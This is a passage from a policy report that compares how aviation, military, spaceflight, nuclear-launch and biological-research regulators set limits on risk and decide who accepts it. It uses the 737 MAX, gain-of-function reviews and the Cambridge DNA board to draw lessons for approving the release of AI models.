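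The American health goals would work badly for AI because the NRC wrote them for people living near a plant. If a regulator allowed everyone in the world an added risk of death of 5 in 10 million a year, it would permit an average of 4,000 deaths a year, or a 1 in 2 million chance each year that everyone dies. The AI system described earlier, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, would easily meet that limit, because its yearly risk to each person is 1 in 80 million, a fortieth of the limit. But it would fail ONR's target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, because its yearly chance of causing one is ten times too high. An AI regulator would therefore need to limit the chance of a catastrophe as well as the risk to each person.

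The Maine Yankee principle would be easier to adopt. A regulator could decide whether an AI model was safe enough to approve without considering how useful or profitable it might be. Legislators or a minister would decide separately whether models of that kind were worth having.

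## Who signs for risk in aviation, spaceflight and weapons programmes

No engineer can rule out every failure that would destroy an airliner. US rules therefore require any such failure to be "extremely improbable", and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new design meets that standard. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the plane. A failure is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen to any plane of that type while the type remains in service. By convention, this means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

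British officials derived the figure in the 1960s, when they were assessing the supersonic airliner Concorde:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that 10% of these came from faults in a plane's systems, or one per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that a plane had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them. Each could then happen once per billion hours.

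Like the American nuclear safety goals, this limit is based on a danger people already lived with. The FAA adopted it in 1982 to keep catastrophic accidents from becoming more likely as planes gained more safety-critical systems.

With narrow exceptions, the FAA doesn't allow a design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. It also doesn't treat a favourable probability calculation as enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

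### Checks by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate, but Congress lets it delegate much of the checking. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has examined designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough engineers to replace them. But Boeing pays and promotes them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that congressional investigators later called this arrangement "conflicted representation".

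Boeing was then finishing the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air.

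Boeing did not classify a failure of MCAS as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. FAA guidance allowed four seconds for this. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a highly critical report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test result. Boeing also asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

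The FAA certified the plane in March 2017, although one faulty sensor could bring it down. Because of Boeing's classification, neither the one-in-a-billion limit nor the ban on catastrophic single failures had prevented this. When FAA staff reviewed the certification of MCAS in early 2019, their draft report still found that Boeing had complied with the rules.

### The decision to keep the 737 MAX flying

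On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS activate more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle such a malfunction. An FAA manager had removed the only mention of MCAS from the draft. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency.

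FAA staff completed a risk estimate for the 737 MAX on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. They expected the fleet to grow to 4,800 planes and assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS failed. Even so, they predicted that without a fix the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life, killing over 2,900 people.

The House investigators put the fleet's life at 30 years. If each plane flew about 3,000 hours a year, 15 crashes would mean one per 29 million flight hours, or about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in a new design. Good Morning America reported a life of about 45 years, which would lower the crash rate to about 23 times the limit.

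The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which the agency expected to take until July 2019. Part of the argument for this was that regulators often tolerate more danger from a plane in service than from a new design, because grounding a fleet is costly and a repair takes time. The FAA's estimate implied one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single plane (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15). About 390 planes flying for eight months would fly 260 such years, so on that estimate the chance of another crash before the repair was only about 3%.

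But the estimate was hard to reconcile with the MAX's record. Before the Lion Air crash, the fleet had never exceeded about 240 planes, and the first had entered service only 17 months earlier. The planes had therefore spent at most 340 combined years in service, so the MAX had crashed at no less than 28 times the predicted rate. One crash is weak evidence of a rate, and the FAA could hope that its directive had better prepared pilots. Still, the whole case for waiting depended on how pilots would react, and Boeing had already overestimated their reactions once.

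It is also unclear who accepted the risk. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office saw the estimate on 11 December. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House investigators that he wasn't familiar with its details. When they suggested that the agency had decided the changes could wait, he replied, "Yes, we did." The FAA refused to tell the committee who else had known about the estimate.

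Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA later in 2019, told Congress that the agency had not really known the root cause of the crash at the time. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known that a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and had already decided that Boeing must change the design.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the planes since the first crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

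Passengers had been able to read about MCAS in newspapers since mid-November, after Boeing described it to airlines, but neither Boeing nor the FAA had told them that the agency was predicting more crashes. The House committee published the FAA's estimate in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. Buying a ticket could not count as consent to a danger that the regulator had calculated but not disclosed. Most of those who died were not American, and their own governments, which could have grounded the plane, had no access to the estimate either.

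### What changed afterwards

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had made the MCAS flight-control software compare readings from two sensors and limited how often it could activate. Pilots also had to train in a simulator for a failure.

A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but tightened it:

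- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.
- Managers may not put undue pressure on them.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical features.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical information.

These reforms deal directly with how MCAS got through certification. They do less about the December 2018 decision, which concerned a plane already in service, though Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's method for estimating such risks.

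The FAA's earlier policy (FAA, 2017), issued the year before the Lion Air crash, already described how officials should assess and accept risk. Its *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) added a definition of acceptance, under which managers who learn of a risk and allow an operation to continue have accepted that risk, whether or not anyone signs. A planned change, such as a new procedure, cannot go ahead without a signature.

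This is a good rule because it stops officials from avoiding responsibility by leaving a form blank. It would also undercut the White House's position that companies alone decide when to release models that officials have tested.

The 2023 policy also sets how senior an official must be to accept a given risk. An associate administrator, the rank Bahrami held, must sign for a high risk, and less senior managers may sign for a medium one. The experts who analyse a risk do not decide whether to accept it. But these ranks are compulsory only for problems that involve more than one of the FAA's main divisions. The engineers who certify planes and the inspectors who oversee pilot training belong to the same division, and officials may delegate the acceptance of risk for airworthiness directives. A decision like the one on the MAX might therefore still not need the signature of the FAA's head of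 aviation safety.

### A rank for each level of risk

The US military has a stricter system for weapons, vehicles and other equipment. Its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts each hazard by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is over the equipment's life. A table then converts the two into a level of risk. The Pentagon's rules say who must accept each level before anyone may expose people to the hazard. NDIA (2015), an association of defence companies, published an Air Force briefing that quotes them:

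| Risk | Example, over the life of one item | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A 1 in 500 chance of a death | The service's chief acquisition official | Yes |
| Serious | A 1 in 10,000 chance of a death | An executive responsible for several programmes | Yes |
| Medium | A 1 in 5 million chance of a death | The programme manager | No |
| Low | A 1 in 500 chance of a trivial injury | The programme manager | No |

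The examples follow the standard's sample probabilities, which a programme may adapt.

A programme manager has to meet a schedule and a budget, and so is the person most tempted to call a hazard acceptable. Sending larger risks up the hierarchy gives the decision to someone with less at stake in the project. It also makes the danger harder to hide, because a senior official has to sign for the risk.

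The users' representative speaks for the people who will operate the equipment. The representative has to be a command or agency equal in standing to the official accepting the risk, so that a junior officer doesn't have to contradict a general. Because soldiers follow orders and can't refuse a dangerous vehicle, it is more important that someone can object on their behalf. This representation is still weaker than consent, because the representative belongs to the same military and also wants the equipment.

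Civilians have no such representative. According to NDIA, the military amended the standard in September 2023 to cover reducing civilian harm. Engineers may now give more thought to people outside the programme, but the programme can still go ahead without those people's agreement.

Local rules can also shorten the chain of approval. At a complex that tests aircraft and engines, U.S. Air Force (2026) rules let the commander approve high risks without consulting anyone outside. The commander's superiors in the safety offices learn of the approval within five working days. A test site may need to move quickly, but telling them afterwards gives them no chance to stop the test.

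MIL-STD-882E would also need more categories of harm above its current worst one, which covers everything from a single death upward. The AI system described earlier, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing a million people, would have a chance of about 1 in 2,000 of doing so over a five-year life. By the standard's sample figures, that is only a "serious" risk, so the same official would sign for it as for a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing one mechanic.

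### Passengers who sign and bystanders who cannot

American law treats people aboard a commercial spacecraft very differently from people underneath it. A company selling trips to space must tell each passenger in writing about the known hazards, that others may be unknown, and the safety record of that kind of vehicle. It must also disclose that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. Passengers can ask questions and must then sign a consent form. Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating passengers' safety until 2028, so an informed adult may board a rocket that would not meet the safety standards for an airliner.

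Even this consent has limits, because nobody can know the odds of an accident on a vehicle that has flown only a dozen times. But passengers know they are taking a gamble, they get the trip they wanted, and they are free not to go.

For the uninvolved public, the company needs a licence from the FAA and must meet numerical limits on every launch:

- The expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public must be no more than 1 in 10,000.
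- No individual member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury.

The company must also take special precautions if a failure could do great harm in a populated area, such as being able to destroy a rocket that goes off course. The limits apply to each launch, not to the industry's yearly total, so the danger grows with the number of launches. But 200 launches a year, each at the collective limit, would kill or seriously injure one person every 50 years on average.

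One explosion could kill both a passenger and a farmer below, and the company could describe the danger equally well to both. Congress relied mainly on disclosure for the passenger because the passenger can refuse to board. A farmer who was told of the danger still couldn't refuse it, so the law limits that danger and requires an official to check that the limit is met.

A transparency-only regime for AI gives the public roughly the same disclosure that a space passenger gets, but no chance to consent or refuse. People learn even less under California's SB 53, because it keeps developers' risk assessments confidential. If disclosure is not enough to let a company expose people to falling debris without their consent, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a model that might help start a pandemic.

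If regulators treated a year of an AI system's operation like a single launch, the system in the example would easily meet the limit for individuals, but its 100 expected deaths would be a million times the collective limit.

### When the president must approve

Some spacecraft carry plutonium or a nuclear reactor for power, and an accident could scatter radioactive material over people in any country. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a reactor on board broke up over northern Canada.

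A 2019 memorandum by President Trump sets out who may approve American launches of spacecraft carrying nuclear systems, dividing the launches into three tiers. For government missions, the head of the responsible agency can approve launches in the lower two tiers, but the president must approve those in the top tier. The top tier includes any launch with at least a 1 in a million chance of an accident that exposes a member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation. A dose of 25 rem is about what an American receives from natural sources in 80 years, and would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer by roughly one percentage point. The top tier also includes launches of reactors that use highly enriched uranium, because the fuel could help someone make a weapon.

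The memorandum limits the president's discretion by stating that the chance of an exposure above 25 rem should not exceed 1 in 100,000. A board of experts from several agencies reviews the safety analysis for the upper two tiers, but it only advises. For commercial launches, the transportation secretary is responsible for the licence.

The president must approve a US government launch carrying nuclear material if it has even a one-in-a-million chance of exposing someone to a radiation dose that would probably never make them ill. No American official has to approve the release of an AI model, even one with a far greater chance of killing a million people. The nuclear rule may be too cautious, since many people fear radiation more than its effects justify. But it shows that a government can reserve particular risks for its most senior elected official without making that official review every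 launch.

### What could work for AI

Graded approval would suit AI because most models pose little risk of catastrophe. Companies could approve those models, a regulator could decide on models that might seriously harm outsiders, and a minister or the president could decide on the few with a real chance of causing mass death. The scale would have to distinguish one death from a million, which the military's scale doesn't. Regulators would also need a rule for models whose danger nobody can estimate. Sending those to a higher authority would be safer than letting the developer assume the risk is low, and would give developers a reason to produce better evidence.

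Naming a person who must answer for the decision would also help. No one can make amends for a million deaths, so a signature is mainly useful before the risk is taken, because the signer has to read the estimate, can expect questions about it and may refuse to sign. After the MAX crashes, an 18-month congressional investigation could not establish which senior officials had known what their own agency predicted.

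Naming a person to accept residual risk is not enough, since OpenAI already gives its chief executive the final decision. In the military system, officials further from the programme must accept the more serious risks. Inside a company, the furthest anyone can be from the programme is the chief executive and the board, who have the most to gain from a release. The higher levels of approval for AI would therefore have to be outside the company.

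Aviation's numbers would be much harder to copy. The one-in-a-billion convention began with a known rate of accidents, and engineers could check it against decades of flights. AI has no record of catastrophes from which to derive a similar limit. Even with aviation's excellent records, the calculation went wrong for the 737 MAX because the danger came from new software and from people reacting in unexpected ways, both of which are central to the danger from AI.

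The harm from a faulty airliner is also mostly limited to one plane at a time. The first MAX crash killed 189 people and revealed the flaw, and regulators could have prevented the second by grounding the fleet. Under those conditions, it makes some sense to accept a risk for eight months while the manufacturer works on a repair, but it makes much less sense if the first accident could be a pandemic. Regulators can also ground every plane of a type within days, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

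The military's requirement for a users' representative may be the most useful idea to adapt. An AI equivalent would speak for the people exposed to a model, have the same standing as the official approving it, and be able to withhold agreement. The Pentagon can appoint such a person easily because it knows which command will use a weapon. For a danger that affects everyone, a government would first need a way to choose someone the public would recognise as its representative.

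## Government review of research that could start a pandemic

Biologists sometimes alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or does more harm. They may want to learn which natural viruses could cause a pandemic, or to test vaccines against a threat before it appears. Regulators call this work "gain-of-function research of concern" to distinguish it from harmless experiments that give an organism a new ability, such as making bacteria produce insulin.

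Laboratory workers know about the danger, have training and protective equipment, and can look for another job. But a worker who catches an altered flu virus without noticing could pass it on at home, and within weeks it might reach people on other continents who had never heard of the experiment. Research may already have started one pandemic. The flu that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

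The US government pays for much of this research, so it can stop an experiment by refusing to fund it. Since 2011 it has repeatedly changed how it decides which experiments to fund.

### Two bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects without a special review of the pandemic risk.

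That review came only when the teams wanted to publish. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the papers could help someone cause a pandemic. In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out the methods. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about their value for spotting dangerous strains, it supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The board could only advise, and the journals *Nature* and *Science* made the final decision. They published both papers in full.

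The board weighed only the benefits and risks of publishing. The teams had already made the viruses, exposing the public to a possible accident. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped similar work in January 2012 and decided for themselves to resume it a year later.

### The 2014 pause

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects. Agencies could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually let ten of the projects continue.

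The advisory board discussed the dangers in public meetings, and NIH published a commissioned study of more than 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits. The study mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, and it didn't settle how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. Two of the best-known estimates of that likelihood differed by a factor of millions.

### From 2,000 expected deaths a year to almost none

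The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby published their estimate in 2014. It concerned a high-security laboratory working for one year on a deadly flu virus that spreads easily:

1. American laboratories handling dangerous pathogens had reported four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year.
2. Models of epidemics suggested that one infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting widespread transmission.
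3. Multiplying these gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
4. Such a pandemic might kill between 20 million people and well over a billion.

The expected toll was therefore between 2,000 (0.0001 × 20 million) and about 1.4 million deaths for each year one laboratory did this work.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that records from other laboratories, working with other pathogens, were a poor guide to the risk in his own. His staff worked with sealed equipment and respirators, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and could get antiviral drugs and go into isolation after an accident. Allowing for these safeguards, he calculated that his research would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability is about 3 million times higher. If a pandemic killed 20 million people, Fouchier's figure would imply an expected toll of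 about 0.0006 deaths per year.

A reviewer can't resolve this disagreement by averaging the two estimates, because averaging adds no evidence and the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33 billion is about 1 in 20,000, while the geometric average, which differs from both figures by the same factor, is about 1 in 18 million.

No real safety record could come close to confirming Fouchier's figure. Even if a laboratory had gone 1,000 years without an infection, a statistician could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance was below about 3 in 1,000. Fouchier's figure depends on multiplying the effects of several safeguards, and it could be far too low if they tend to fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 accidents. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one accident in a million. But if one careless or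 exhausted worker defeats all three in 1 accident out of 1,000, the danger is a thousand times greater. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may be too high, because the infections they counted came from laboratories that may have been less careful than Fouchier's.

The reviewer can then work out how sure they must be that Fouchier is right before approving a project. Suppose the project would save 100 lives a year on average through better vaccines, and a pandemic would kill 20 million people. On expected deaths alone, the project breaks even if its yearly chance of causing a pandemic is 5 in a million. A reviewer who gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate a 5% chance of being right, and otherwise believes Fouchier, reaches that figure (0.05 × 0.0001). The reviewer should therefore approve the project only if they are more than 95% sure that Fouchier is right. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's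 highest estimate, they would need to be more than 99.99% sure.

If researchers could learn nearly the same thing from a weakened virus, reviewers can refuse the more dangerous experiment without settling the odds of a pandemic, because little would be lost. If no safer experiment exists, someone still has to decide whether the applicant must prove the work is safe or the objector must prove it is dangerous. Neither Fouchier, who ran one of the laboratories, nor Lipsitch, who was campaigning to stop such work, was well placed to make that choice for everyone else.

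### A review that few projects reached

NIH ended the pause in December 2017 and added a review for grants to make viruses more dangerous, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. NIH staff picked out the proposals that needed this review. A committee of officials from across the health department then reviewed them and made recommendations, and NIH decided whether to fund them. Approval required that the benefits justify the risks, that no safer method be equally effective, and that the work be ethically justifiable.

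These were sensible criteria, but the committee reviewed only three projects in about five years. The definition covered little research, and the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it. NIH was helping to fund work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but did not refer the work because it judged that those viruses were not known to infect people. That judgement drew fierce criticism after Covid-19 appeared in the same city, although NIH later said the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

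The health department published its criteria but kept the reviewers' names and their reasoning secret. In 2018 it approved new bird-flu work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the public learned of the approvals from a news report in 2019.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. Researchers and their universities would have identified risky projects. The government department paying for the most dangerous ones would then have reviewed them. It would still have made the decision, and could have found that the benefits justified the risks. The rules were public, but they did not require open meetings on individual projects.

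President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, his order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the replacement. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. According to a notice relayed by the University of Maine, NIH carried this out by terminating support for such projects abroad, suspending support for the rest, and telling all grant holders to check their own research.

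NIH paused about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Agency heads could make exceptions, subject to White House review. The order and the notice were public, but neither gave reasons for stopping any particular project. Reason reported in September 2025 that the White House had missed its own deadline, and the replacement policy came more than ten months late.

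### What the July 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, achieves one, or has a substantial risk of doing so:

- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccination against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
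- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating one that has died out

The first category includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and a loss of agricultural trade. The policy doesn't state how likely such consequences must be. By contrast, British nuclear regulators aim to keep the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people below 1 in 100,000.

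### Who reviews and who decides

Research that might produce a banned outcome can still receive money after a review:

1. The lead researcher declares in writing whether the project could be dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to make a first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If a federal agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and plan changes to the experiment that will avoid the banned outcomes.
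4. A single national board, called the independent third-party review body, examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The funding agency decides.

The board's members must have no conflicts of interest, and their expertise must range from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement. The board will publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. It can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not risky. The audits would address a major weakness of the 2017 process, in which a project escaped review if nobody referred it.

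The policy is unclear about whether benefits can justify an experiment. It starts from the position that in some clear cases they can't, and the board confirms only that a project falls outside the ban, not that it is worth the danger. Better containment of the kind Fouchier described probably wouldn't be enough either, because researchers must change the experiment itself. But a footnote to the ban calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. Agency heads can also ask for a review within 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks and the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

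An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. Researchers who discover they are doing banned work must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and they can face penalties for failing to recognise it. Recipients must also agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly lies to get federal money.

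### Work that the government does not fund

A company that takes no federal money can continue research in all seven categories. The policy only "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may hurt its chances of federal funding later. Universities with federal grants must report their privately funded risky projects to the government once a year, but the government will treat the reports as confidential business information. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law. Existing law covers part of the gap by requiring anyone who keeps certain listed pathogens to register with the government, whoever funds the work.

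In August, NIH proposed to narrow the gap. The draft biosafety rules in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, even if someone else pays for the project. They would still not cover a private laboratory with no NIH funding.

The July policy also does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A researcher may use AI to design a new pathogen, although making it in a federally funded laboratory could fall under the ban. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology rather than prohibit funding for it.

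### What agencies had in place by December

Federal agencies had until 18 October to create the review board, but there was little public sign of it by early December. The policy gives two deadlines for their instructions to researchers, 120 days (17 November) in one passage and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised the agency's guidance within 120 days. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, NIH had not yet issued its requirements, and the projects it had flagged in 2025 remained paused.

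Universities have until January to set up their own committees, and they cannot submit risky proposals to an agency until they have done so. The government was therefore refusing projects well before it had a working procedure for approving any.

### Too secret, too close to the funder or too vague

Critics of the older reviews complained mainly that the government made decisions in secret and that funders judged their own projects. The biologists Alina Chan and Kevin Esvelt have each called for NIH to answer to an independent authority, according to the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation. The new board only partly addresses these concerns, because the funding agencies set it up and it can only advise them. Reason pointed out that oversight outside the department that funds the work would require an act of Congress. A U.S. Senate bill would create a Life Sciences Research Security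 Board that could make binding decisions.

Infectious disease researchers worry more about losing useful work. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps to detect and treat disease. 虎嗅网 reported that the immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects the policy to discourage all infectious disease research. The paused tuberculosis projects support this concern. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, but research on how it resists drugs can easily seem to fall under one of the seven banned outcomes.

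ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls the new rules "a single, clear standard" in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, told reporters that the policy was so uncertain in practice that it could prove too lax or too strict. He seems right, since almost everything depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". They could approve nearly any experiment if they read the phrase narrowly, or stop ordinary work on drug resistance if they read it broadly. Published examples would help, as would a rough limit on the probability of a pandemic, though experts would still argue about whether a project met it.

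### Using the same power over AI

American officials can refuse an experiment that might start a pandemic, a power that California's SB 53 does not give them over AI models. But they mostly refuse by withholding public money, which would have little effect on frontier AI developers because most of their money comes from investors and customers. Privately funded work is a gap in the oversight of biology, but it makes up nearly all of frontier AI, so a government that wanted the same power there would need a law like the proposed MONITOR Act, which would apply regardless of who paid for the model.

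The timing of the biological review would be easier to copy. In 2011 officials considered the danger only after the altered viruses existed. Pre-release tests of AI models also come late, since the developer has already trained the model and may be using it internally. Under the 2026 policy, researchers must assess an experiment before they receive funding, keep reassessing it, and stop if it becomes dangerous. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to get approval before a large training run, and to halt and report within 24 hours if the model unexpectedly crossed a capability threshold.

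## Referendums, local vetoes and citizen review boards

Officials and scientists have made most decisions about dangerous biological research, but in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents to consider one. Biologists at Harvard and MIT wanted to do recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They usually put the combined DNA into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and some scientists feared that an altered strain could escape and spread disease. In June the NIH had issued guidelines that ranked laboratories by how strictly they contained organisms, from P1 to P4, the strictest, and the argument in Cambridge was mainly about P3 laboratories.

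The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, fiercely opposed the work. After two public hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a review board.

### The Cambridge review board

A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) records how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a board of scientists, who were already quarrelling about the danger, because he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. He instead appointed eight residents, none of them a research biologist. The group was not very representative of the city, as it included the city's health commissioner, a doctor who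 specialised in infectious diseases, a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board.

Sullivan asked them whether P3 research might harm public health within Cambridge. They could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' safety committees, but their role was only advisory. They met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

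In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The most important was that P3 experiments use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought this strict enough for P4 work. The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, replied that it added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, still praised the board's judgement.

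The council rejected a total ban proposed by Vellucci and then adopted the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required institutions to:

- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff
- include on their own safety committees at least one unaffiliated community representative, approved by a city health board
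- test whether altered organisms resisted common antibiotics
- try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers' bodies
- report any unusual illness among those workers to the city

The ordinance also banned experiments that needed stricter containment than this, and created a city committee to review every proposal. The health commissioner could close a laboratory that broke the rules, and the fine was $200 a day. The Economist's *One city’s concern* put the total delay to research at seven months.

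The residents understood a technical dispute well enough to satisfy eminent scientists on both sides. They also argued in their report that new knowledge can't justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept it. This comes close to requiring consent, though eight people and a council consented on behalf of about 100,000.

Some academics disliked the precedent. *Who Decides Who Decides?*, published in 1977, expresses concern about what would follow if universities gave up their exclusive right to decide whether such research should go ahead. The concern had some basis, since the city banned certain experiments outright. But the board dealt with the danger to people outside the laboratory, and a university's freedom to choose its research doesn't obviously extend to endangering them.

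In 1981 the council extended the rules to private companies by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci dissenting, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, stayed, and the Boston area became the world's leading centre for the industry. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* describes research by Robin Scheffler, who argues that clear local rules gave companies and their lenders the certainty to build. The Cambridge Public Health Department, which runs the oversight process, says in *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) that residents "feel protected by the process".

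One councillor who wanted the research to continue said that the city couldn't really stop it, because scientists would otherwise do it "in their basements in Belmont", the next town. Dalton quotes her remark in *City Council Approves DNA Research* as an argument against a ban. The remark also shows that the board's task was too narrow. An infection that escaped from Harvard could have reached Belmont or Boston within a day, but Sullivan had asked the board only about health in Cambridge, and all its members were Cambridge residents.

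### National votes on nuclear power

Austria held a national referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant on 5 November 1978, when the plant was already finished. Voters decided whether a law to start it up should take effect (Wikipedia, *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*). Turnout was 64%, and 50.47% voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes. According to the House of Austrian History, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which encouraged the conservative opposition to campaign against the plant. Some of the decisive votes were therefore probably about Kreisky.

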